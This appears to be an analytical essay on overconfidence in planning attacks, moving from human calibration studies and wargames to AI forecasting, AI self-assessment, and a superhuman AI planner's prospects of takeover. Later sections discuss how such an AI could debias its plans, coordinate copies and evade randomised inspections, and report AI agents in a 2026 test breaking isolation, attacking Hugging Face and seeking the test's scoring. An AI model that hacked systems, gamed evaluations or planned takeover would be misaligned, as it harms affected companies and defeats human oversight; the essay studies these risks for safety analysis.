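Of the statements the officials rated 90 per cent likely, 57 per cent were true, and of those they rated 10 per cent likely, 32 per cent were true. Had the officials been well calibrated, the figures would have been 90 and 10 per cent. When they claimed certainty, by answering 0 or 100, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The table compares them with members of the public who took one of the same surveys online, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. The volunteers answered different questions,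 so that comparison is loose.

| Stated chance | True, for officials | True, for the public | True, for Good Judgment volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent rating scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25.

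They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but they were so overconfident that they lost the benefit of it. Of the statements they rated at 90 per cent, 57 per cent were true. Answering 57 per cent for those statements would have scored 0.245 on average, while their answer of 90 per cent scored a worse 0.354.

The officials were also more likely to believe a false statement than to doubt a true one. To check that the wording did not cause this, Friedman randomly split some groups in half and gave the halves opposite versions of a question. For example, one half judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other judged the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. Each answer was therefore about five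 points too high on average.

A commander who asks his staff whether an attack will succeed invites the same error. He could instead ask half of them whether the attack will succeed and the other half whether the defender will hold out. If the first half put the attack's chance at 65 per cent and the second half put the defender's at 45, the total would be 110, so at least one group would be too confident. Scaling both figures down to total 100 would give the attack a 59 per cent chance. A correction of that size would remove only a small part of the overconfidence in the survey, where a stated 90 per cent was 33 points too high.

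### From a quiz to a plan

The survey's respondents were the kind of people who plan operations. They were even more overconfident on 2,546 forecasts than on questions about the present, though Friedman cannot say whether the two sets of questions were equally hard.

However, the task differed from planning in several ways. The officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting, while a staff can spend months on a plan, gathering more information and arguing about it. The officials' careers did not depend on their answers. They had not picked the statements from a set of alternatives for looking the most promising, so the optimizer's curse did not apply. A defender also responds to an attack, whereas NATO's defence spending does not change when someone guesses at it.

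The choice of questions matters too, because quiz writers tend to like facts that surprise people. In 1991 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues asked people which of two German cities was larger. When they drew the cities at random instead of choosing the questions, the usual overconfidence disappeared. Friedman's questions covered many subjects and his results held for nearly all of them, but the size of the gap probably depends partly on how hard the questions were.

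Careful written analysis can even lead to underconfidence. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were systematically underconfident. Two smaller studies of American intelligence judgements found a mixture of errors. Analysts who expect their superiors to check a forecast may hedge it more than they would a quick survey answer.

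But leaders don't always wait for careful analysis. Friedman's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which senior officials based partly on an intuition that the army could easily stabilise the country afterwards. He also notes that discussion can correct a group's errors if its members think differently, but can make those errors worse if the members think alike. People who plan a coup or a secret invasion usually work with a few colleagues they trust, so they lose much of the benefit of having others look at the plan.

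### A wargame over diamonds

Friedman measured only how sure people were, but Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues linked confidence to the decision to attack in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). They recruited 200 volunteers to play the leaders of imaginary countries disputing a border region where diamonds had been found. Players could spend money on the army, invest it in industry or keep it in reserve, and they could negotiate with their opponent or go to war.

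Before the game, each player predicted their final rank among the 200. The actual ranks had to average 100.5, but the predictions averaged considerably better than that. The players who ranked themselves highest were more likely to attack without provocation, and they tended to do worse than players with lower expectations.

Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Across the whole group, players with more testosterone in their saliva expected more success, but this correlation did not appear among the men alone or the women alone, so the researchers could not separate the effect of testosterone from that of any other difference between the sexes.

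The experiment comes closer to planning an attack than a quiz does, because the players acted on their expectations. But they were volunteers playing for small sums, not officers who could be hanged for losing. They also predicted their final rank, not whether a particular attack would work. And a person who enjoys taking risks might both rank himself highly and attack, without his confidence causing the attack. The result is some evidence that overconfident people are more likely to choose war, and so that the plans in the historical record come disproportionately from them.

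### A "fair chance" in Cuba

The wording of an adviser's estimate can also make a leader overconfident about a plan. Early in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their report to the civilian leadership said the plan had a "fair chance" of ultimate success. Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later said he had meant odds of about three to one against, though some accounts give his figure as 30 per cent. President Kennedy approved a landing, and on 17 April about 1,400 exiles went ashore at the Bay of Pigs. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them.

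Suppose a president will approve a plan if he thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. His adviser puts the chance at 30 per cent and writes "fair", which the president takes to mean 60 per cent. The president then approves a plan that his adviser expected to fail, though neither misjudged the military facts.

Gray explained what he had meant only after the landing failed, when he had good reason to remember having doubts. The reviewers had also assessed a different plan, a landing near the town of Trinidad, beside mountains where the exiles could have hidden. Kennedy wanted something less conspicuous, so the CIA moved the landing to a beach surrounded by swamp, and he later cut back the air strikes meant to protect it. The CIA's own planners were also far more optimistic than Gray, so the president might have gone ahead even if the Joint Chiefs had written "30 per cent". The phrase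 "fair chance" shows how an estimate can sound more optimistic by the time it reaches the person who decides, but it doesn't fully explain the decision.

American intelligence agencies now recommend a standard list of phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", each meant to cover a known range of probabilities. Friedman had some of the officials he studied answer with these phrases instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. With an agreed vocabulary, a president can understand how confident an adviser is, but the adviser may still be overconfident.

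### Contests between attackers and defenders

In the wargame one player could decide to attack, but a coup or an invasion needs many people to act together. *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) tested how much harder this makes an attack. Three attackers faced three defenders, and each player started with 20 experimental euros. Everyone chose how much to pay into their side's pool, and nobody got that money back. If the attackers' pool was larger, they shared all the money the defenders had kept. Otherwise, all six players kept whatever they had not paid in.

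Suppose each of the three defenders pays 6 euros, for a total of 18. If each of the three attackers pays 7, their total of 21 is enough to win. They take the defenders' remaining 42 euros, and each attacker finishes with 27. But if one attacker pays nothing, the other two raise only 14 and the attack fails. Those two are left with 13 euros each, while the third still has 20. An attacker who doubts that his partners will pay should therefore keep his money. A defender has less to gain from holding back, because he loses everything he has kept if the attackers win.

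*Political games of attack and defence* sets out the equilibrium for a contest between an individual attacker and an individual defender. Neither side has a single best amount to spend, because the attacker wants to strike when the defence is weak and the defender wants to spend just enough to match the attack, so both choose their amounts partly at random. In equilibrium, the attacker does not attack about 37 per cent of the time, and seldom makes a weak attack.

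De Dreu and colleagues calculated that if everyone played the equilibrium of the three-a-side game, attackers would win 32 per cent of the rounds. Across 46 groups of six people, they won only 22.5 per cent, because attackers paid less than the equilibrium amount and defenders paid more. The roughly two rounds in three that attackers would fail to win at equilibrium include some in which no attacker pays anything, so not all of them are failed attacks. Still, most of the attackers' low success rate comes from the rules of the contest and would remain if nobody misjudged anything.

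The researchers then tried two ways of helping the attackers. In one experiment, players could pay to fine members of their own side. This cut the share of attackers who paid nothing from 23 to 13 per cent, but attacks did not succeed more often. In the other, the members of each side moved in turn and could see what their partners had paid. The attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 35 per cent. Seeing a partner pay apparently helped more than the threat of a fine. Similarly, an officer is more likely to join a coup when he can see that others have joined.

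#### Timing and surprise

An attacker who acts alone can wait for a good moment. *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (De Dreu and Gross, 2019) describes an experiment in which 35 pairs of people played 40 rounds in each role. The attackers who earned the most were those who struck hardest after their opponent had been spending little on defence. Lone attackers also seem to win more often than groups do, about a third of the time in another set of experiments. In a further study, mentally tiring tasks made attackers more aggressive but had no effect on defenders. At least some bad attacks may therefore come from impatience that a planner who never tired would not have.

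Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns*, found less benefit from watching the opponent. They reanalysed a three-a-side contest with 528 players in all-male or all-female groups. Attacks succeeded in 26 per cent of the men's rounds and 19 per cent of the women's. Defenders who adjusted their payments to the attackers' recent behaviour won more often, but attackers who did the same gained nothing. Attackers whose payments varied most from round to round did better. The results may differ from those of the one-on-one contests because attackers in a group can time their own payments but not their partners'. These are correlations, though, and an attacker's success depended partly on what their two partners did.

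#### Outside the laboratory

De Dreu and colleagues believe that attackers succeed about a third of the time in many settings. Wolves, lions and other animals that hunt in groups catch prey that fights back in 33 per cent of attempts. Companies complete about 40 per cent of hostile takeovers, the ones that the target's board has rejected. In military disputes since 1816 between a state that wanted change and one that did not, they counted 239 successes for the challenger, 1,057 failures and 260 unclear outcomes. If we leave out the unclear cases, the challenger succeeded 18 per cent of the time. If we count them all as successes, the figure is 32 per cent. (De Dreu and colleagues give 38, apparently because they left the unclear cases out of the total.)

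The similarity between these rates is probably a coincidence. Of the 1,057 failed challenges, 985 ended in stalemate, and the database includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. Coups succeed about half the time, and so does the side that starts a war. A wolf can survive two failed hunts for every kill, while a colonel who fails once may not get another attempt. The contests are more useful for showing why coordination is difficult than for predicting how often real attacks succeed. They are also of little use for studying overconfidence, because nobody asked the players to estimate their chances before each round.

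### When overconfidence pays

De Dreu and Gross suggest that overconfidence may remain common, even if it makes people start fights they lose, because it helps attackers by making them try harder and persist. They also suggest that defenders are unlikely to be overconfident because underestimating an attacker can be disastrous, but this does not fit history very well. In 1904, Russia's leaders were sure they could defeat Japan, and Japan attacked and won.

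Dominic Johnson, who had worked on the wargame, later helped to build a computer model in which overconfidence is an advantage. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulates 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. In every round, each state collects resources from its provinces and compares its strength with that of its neighbours. It uses their true strength but multiplies its own by a fixed "confidence factor", which is above 1 for overconfident states and below 1 for underconfident ones. It then attacks the neighbour it has the highest estimated chance of beating, if that estimate is above one half. The states' real resources determine the odds of victory, and the winner takes a province.

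At the start, half the states are overconfident and half are underconfident. One might expect the overconfident ones to die out, since their extra wars are against stronger opponents. Instead, they usually took over the map. In one typical run, the surviving states overestimated their own strength about fourfold. Johnson and colleagues give three reasons:

- Overconfident states fight more wars. Many are destroyed, but a few win several times in a row, and each victory makes the next one easier.
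- They often attack a weak state at the same time as its other neighbours do, so the victim has to divide its forces.
- When states require very good odds before they attack, accurate states pass up wars they would probably have won, and overconfident states do not.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. Extremely overconfident states did badly. If states were willing to attack at worse than even odds, underconfidence worked better, because it kept them out of wars they would probably lose. The advantage of overconfidence also shrank as wars became more damaging. The model has no defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge would protect weak states. They do not claim that overconfidence still benefits countries today.

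In the model, a state that believes it is four times as strong as it really is will attack any neighbour less than four times its true strength. A state that knew its true strength could adopt the same rule and get the same benefit. Johnson and colleagues argue that overconfidence is simpler, since it needs less information than a deliberate policy of taking risks. That may explain why people evolved to be overconfident, but it doesn't give a planner who can calculate their chances a reason to overestimate them.

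The first advantage also goes to overconfident states as a group, not to each one. If a hundred rulers each gamble their country on a one in ten chance, about ten will win and be remembered as bold, though each of them had a 90 per cent chance of ruin. The leader of a coup or a decisive attack usually makes only one attempt, so he cannot rely on a later victory to make up for a defeat.

### What two minutes of training changed

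Friedman randomly chose some of the officials to read a short text at the start of the survey. The text explained that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain, and it included a graph of their results. The officials spent about two minutes on it. Those who saw the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not.

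The training removed about 40 per cent of the gap between the untrained officials and someone who answered 50 per cent to everything, but the trained officials still did worse than that person. Friedman attributes 91 per cent of the improvement to greater caution. Untrained officials' answers were on average 28 percentage points from 50 per cent, and trained officials' answers were 23 points from it. The officials had learned nothing new about NATO or Russia. Since each official took only one survey, Friedman can't say whether the effect lasted, and he suggests testing people repeatedly. The Good Judgment Project did get better forecasts from people who had taken an hour of online training.

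Training of this kind therefore mainly corrects excessive certainty and does much less to help a planner tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose a general rates ten plans at 90 per cent each, but only 57 per cent of such plans work. If he learns to rate them at 57 per cent and will attack only at 70 or above, he will cancel all ten. He will avoid about four defeats but also give up about six victories, because he still does not know which plans would have worked.

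To find the six, the planner needs to know more about the particular attack, such as how many reserves the defender has or whether his own officers will obey. Without such facts, he may lower an estimate that was right. Israel's generals could have made that mistake before their well-rehearsed air attack of 1967.

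## What tests of AI systems show about their forecasting and planning

In 2026 AI systems became about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions about the next few months. In simulated crises they usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but sometimes missed the one that decided the game. When researchers asked them whether they would complete a task, they greatly overestimated their chances. These results don't show superhuman planning, although the forecasting results have changed so fast that most comparisons from before 2026 are out of date.

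### Forecasting the news

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions as people. Most bots use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, with added software that searches the news and combines several answers. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

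In the tournament then under way, bots nearly closed the gap. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The score on a yes-or-no question is essentially 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', so zero means a tie. The bots averaged −1.25, against −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave 60 per cent to something that then happened, the bots would score −1.25 by giving it about 59 per cent and −20 by giving it about 49 per cent.

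| Form of question | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

With only 99 questions, the margin of error runs from about −5 to +2, too wide to tell which team was better. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Individually, the professionals still looked stronger, with nine of the ten collecting more points than any single bot.

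On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. They covered at most about four months ahead, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, calls such wins closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests.

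Reports of trading profits call for more caution, because bots that make large gains get publicity and bots that lose money rarely do. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. This came to public notice because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

### Are they as good as superforecasters?

Superforecasters are the people who did best in the Good Judgment Project and similar contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on its test. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices, while the rest come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. A system from the firm Cassi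 AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data do not rule out equal accuracy. The institute also had not collected forecasts from superforecasters since 2024, and it used statistical extrapolation to compare their accuracy with that of newer systems on newer questions. It plans to collect new forecasts from people this autumn.

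Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. Superforecasters normally work in teams, but those in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Several of the supposedly harder questions were easy to settle from records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment adds that Metaculus's professionals have beaten the bots by a large margin in every contest, but the spring result no longer supports this.

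The most serious objection is that bots may be copying prediction markets. On many questions they can see the market price, which already sums up what other people think. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, counted 527 forecasters that had taken the institute's test by 11 August. Of those with enough finished market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median did not beat it either, so the result doesn't show that people forecast better. But it matters for someone planning a surprise attack, who can't get a market price on the plan without revealing it.

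A planner also wants to know what will happen if he seizes the radio station, compared with what will happen if he waits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the two futures happens.

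Once an attack begins, planners have to revise their forecasts as reports come in. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study, EvolveCast, in which models given new evidence revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

None of the tournament scores covers only questions about war. Metaculus's questions included geopolitics and elections, but its analysis divides the results by question format, so a system could have a good average and still forecast military events poorly.

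### Knowledge and calibration

A forecaster's score depends on both knowledge and calibration. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, includes a system that its developers tested on 177 past questions. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. A statistical adjustment to its stated probabilities, which gave it no new information about the world, improved its score to 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's. However, the crowd's forecasts did not get the same adjustment. According to the review, such tests are also unreliable because a bot searching for news about a past event may find the result.

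Live tournaments avoid that problem. They give less direct evidence on calibration, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* lists occasional overconfidence and mistakes with probability among AI forecasters' remaining flaws.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

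The 2026 results are consistent with this, since one would expect AI to tie with a team of professionals if both were near the limit. But the two would also tie for a short time if AI were overtaking the professionals. The bots gained nearly 19 points in a year, and only later tournaments can show whether they level off near zero. It may also become hard to compare AI with unaided people, since human forecasters already use AI for their research.

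Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about accuracy, AI has made forecasts far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the firm FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether a new project would help halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent, on the grounds that several difficult things would all have to go right. A human staff fails to account for this when it judges each part of a plan separately and doesn't multiply the probabilities.

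Forecasts that take little effort to produce could also make the optimizer's curse worse, because a planner could compare far more plans. If it compares a thousand plans that each have a 60 per cent chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, the best-looking plan will appear to have about a 92 per cent chance.

### Opponents and accidents in wargames

An attacker's opponent also tries to predict him. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

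The possible moves ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number that the models could not see. Nuclear threats began at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The table shows how far the forecasts were from the opponent's actual moves.

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
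|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne reasonably considers the models generally accurate, though a player who expected the opponent to repeat its last move might also have done well. The large underestimates were rare, but some led to defeat. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

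GPT-5.2 had given its opponents good reason to expect restraint. In games without a deadline it played cautiously and lost all four against the other models. When a deadline made defeat certain unless it acted, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still forecast something milder. Human planners make the same mistake when they judge a defender by how he behaved when he had less to lose.

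To add friction to the game, Payne also had the program sometimes replace a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one and tell only the side whose move it had changed. This happened on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing a less aggressive move. In one of those games, it had described its strikes as controlled and strictly limited.

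The program prompted models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none did. Some reasoned that seeming reckless could help them. Their opponents treated the accidental moves as deliberate. The opponents had no direct way to tell which moves were accidents, but a model that had suffered accidents had reason to suspect that the other side had too. Payne points out that people also make this error, blaming an opponent's character for what circumstances caused.

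Models did worse in earlier wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one in which five models faced a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing each time from 27 options. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers could find no predictable pattern. Payne cites another in which models were more aggressive than national security experts and could not account for differences between opponents. The models in his own games did distinguish between opponents, which may be a real improvement.

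However, predicting another language model may be easier than predicting a general. Payne's players were all language models that had learned from much the same kind of text. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tested eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland, also had no human participants. It warns that its results show patterns in the training text about how presidents are expected to act, not a model thinking like a president. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does include people. It gave six models and a group of MBA participants the same briefings and choices in four simulated crises. Business students are a useful comparison, but they are not military planners.

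### Predicting their own success

An AI that considered a takeover would have to judge its own abilities as well as its opponents'. The evidence clearly suggests that AI systems are overconfident about their own abilities. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They then showed each finished solution to another copy of the same model and asked how likely it was to be correct.

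| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If GPT-5.2 Codex had acted only when it put its chance of success at 70 per cent or higher, it would have gone ahead on the average task in this test and failed about two times in three.

Asking several models did little to guard against wrong predictions. Before any work began, all three models predicted the same result, success or failure, on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. The British and American officials who agreed in June 1941 that the Soviet Union would soon collapse were also wrong.

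Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so they became more cautious but no better at distinguishing the two. Two minutes of training had much the same effect on Friedman's officials. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad solutions than for good ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

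Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how overconfidence affects decisions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

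The models saw the result of each contract they accepted. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and made larger profits, while others, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed. Even after repeated failures, all of them predicted success more than half the time. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their mistakes came from the estimates.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances of success again after every step of a longer programming task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Newer and larger models were generally no better at judging their chances in advance, although successive Claude models improved.

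*Blind Spots* (October 2026) shows that later models have the same problem. Models estimated their chances of success on computing tasks before starting them. All of them were too optimistic, by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 to 41 on a harder set. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rate fell. If that pattern held for far more difficult tasks, an AI would be most overconfident about something like a takeover. But the gap between the two sets was only two or three points, which is weak evidence about tasks that much harder.

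Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge currently limits the danger from misaligned AI, because an agent that can't tell when it will fail is more likely to try something and be caught. They add that calibration could improve quickly. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction cut the average gap between GPT-5.2's estimated and actual success rates on programming tasks from 42 points to 1. The correction works because it draws on many past attempts, and although an AI could collect thousands of its own programming results, it would have no record of earlier takeovers.

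The same kinds of model can therefore forecast oil prices about as well as experts and still misjudge their own performance on programming tasks. One likely reason is that the best forecasting bots combine several models and check how often similar events have happened, while these experiments mostly asked one model for its estimate. An AI with time to prepare could use the bots' more careful methods to assess its own plans.

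### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation.

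METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September a US senator opened an inquiry.

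The agents broke into a real company, which makes the incident more worrying than anything in a wargame. But they were apparently after information about a test, which they could get without keeping control of anything afterwards. To seize power, they would have had to predict how governments, companies and armies would respond, and keep control while those groups fought back. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could take over, or whether it would judge its chances correctly.

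The July attack is somewhat better evidence about coordination. Several hundred agents joined it although no person had ordered it, whereas human plotters often struggle to recruit a few garrisons. But an officer who picks the wrong side may be shot, and these agents faced no comparable risk, so their willingness to join one another doesn't show that they would do so in a contest for power.

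## How much a superhuman planner's better modelling would change

In 2026 AI systems forecast events over the next few months about as well as human experts do, but they greatly overrate their own work. The argument about takeover concerns a *superhuman planner*, an AI that forecasts and plans better than the best human staffs in every relevant field. Nobody has built one. Working for Germany in 1941, such a planner would probably have found more of the Soviet divisions that German intelligence missed. Germany might still have lost the war, because some of the things that ruin an attack happen only after it begins.

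Better modelling prevents a failure only if it leads the planner to repair the plan, postpone it or pick another.

### Bias

Of the causes of failure, biased judgement is the easiest to correct. A planner that records its forecasts can check whether it is as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, and adjust if it is. It can also test whether wording affects its answers, as Friedman did, by giving two copies of itself opposite versions of a question.

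But the planner would have no record of forecasts about AI takeovers. It would have to estimate its usual error from other contests, such as network break-ins or wars between people, and assume that its error about a takeover would be the same size.

More accurate estimates would also shrink the optimizer's curse. The table gives the average estimated chance of success for the best-looking plan when every plan's true chance is 60 per cent. Estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in one column and by 2 in the other.

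| Plans compared | Estimate with 10-point errors | Estimate with 2-point errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 63% |
| 100 | 85% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 66% |

Even if the planner compared a million plans, 2-point errors would raise the average estimate only to about 70 per cent.

When plans differ in quality, accuracy also helps the planner choose a better one. Suppose ten plans have true chances of success that average 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A staff with 10-point errors will rate its favourite at about 82 per cent on average, and that plan will succeed about 71 per cent of the time. A planner with 2-point errors will be less confident, rating its favourite at about 76 per cent on average, but that plan will succeed about 75 per cent of the time.

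The 2-point error is an assumption, and a generous one for an event that has never happened. It also leaves out errors that affect every plan alike, such as misjudging how quickly engineers could shut down a data centre.

### Hidden facts

A superhuman planner could combine satellite photographs, shipping records, telephone traffic and stolen files, and notice connections that a human staff would miss. Some past forecasters could have forecast better just by reading what their own governments already held, such as the British trainers' reports on Ukraine's army.

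A defender who knows that an AI may be reading his files can keep the important ones on paper and plant false ones for it to find. Fearon argues that governments have reasons to mislead, and those reasons are stronger when the enemy reading the files believes it has seen everything.

Other facts are missing because nobody recorded them. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises a paper by Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, who argues that AI will often predict poorly "not because it is AI but because it does not have enough data". His main example is a competition in which 160 research teams used machine learning to predict how families with unmarried parents would fare over the following year. The teams had years of unusually detailed data, but their models did only slightly better than chance.

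The competition took place before the current generation of AI, and newer methods might do better. An attack also depends less on single households than on large groups, whose behaviour is easier to predict. But it can depend heavily on a few individuals, such as a president deciding whether to leave his capital. Sunstein concedes that a powerful AI with enough data might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system, though he thinks some ranges will never become narrow. A planner could then know that its attack had a 70 per cent chance of success but be unable to find out in advance whether it would succeed.

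### The defender's reaction

Some reactions follow from things a planner can study in advance. France had railways before 1914, the Soviet Union had lists of reservists, and German workers had shown in 1918 that they would strike against a government. A good enough planner would have allowed for the reactions these made possible, and might have found a way to prevent them, for instance by destroying the railway junctions first.

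Other reactions depend on decisions that the defender has not yet made, and a defender can deliberately make those hard to predict. If a garrison can guard only one of two gates each night, and its commander tosses a coin at dusk to choose, an attacker who could read the commander's mind at noon would still pick the wrong gate half the time. In the equilibrium of the laboratory contests between attackers and defenders, both sides also choose partly at random.

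Few commanders choose their moves at random, and those who try usually fall into patterns that a careful observer can detect. But a government worried about a superhuman planner could use a random number generator to decide which servers to inspect and when. This is easy to do, and the planner could not predict the inspections by thinking harder. It would need an attack that works whichever server the government inspects.

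### Copies that may not defect

In August 1991 the head of the KGB could not tell whether his own assault group would obey him. An AI that worked through thousands of copies of itself might not have this problem. If the copies have the same goals and reason in the same way, each can predict the others by working out what it would do itself. They would then avoid the uncertainty of two garrison commanders who cannot tell which side the other will take.

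Copies of an AI may still differ because developers give them different instructions and extra training for different jobs, and because they accumulate different memories. Each copy's goals may also refer to itself. If each one's main goal is to keep itself running, their goals conflict when only one can. Systems from different companies start out less alike, so a plan that needs several of them looks more like an ordinary conspiracy.

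Similar copies may also all change sides at once, a danger that human plotters rarely face. An officer who informs on a coup does so for his own reasons, but if a message persuades one copy to report the plot, it may persuade every other copy that reads it. Similarity makes a lone traitor less likely, but it may not reduce the chance of a mass defection. A false report that deceives one copy may also deceive them all.

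An AI would also need people until machines could run the power stations and repair the chip factories. Kapp's soldiers held Berlin in 1920 but could not make the trains run. An AI that had taken over the world's computers might similarly be unable to make electricians work.

### Chance and the pinball table

A planner with no bias, no missing files and no traitors would still face *irreducible uncertainty*, which reasoning cannot remove because nobody can observe the facts finely enough or in time. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the AI research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to show that such limits exist for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Forecasters can predict the weather for several days, but after about ten days their simulations do worse than the historical average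 for the time of year.

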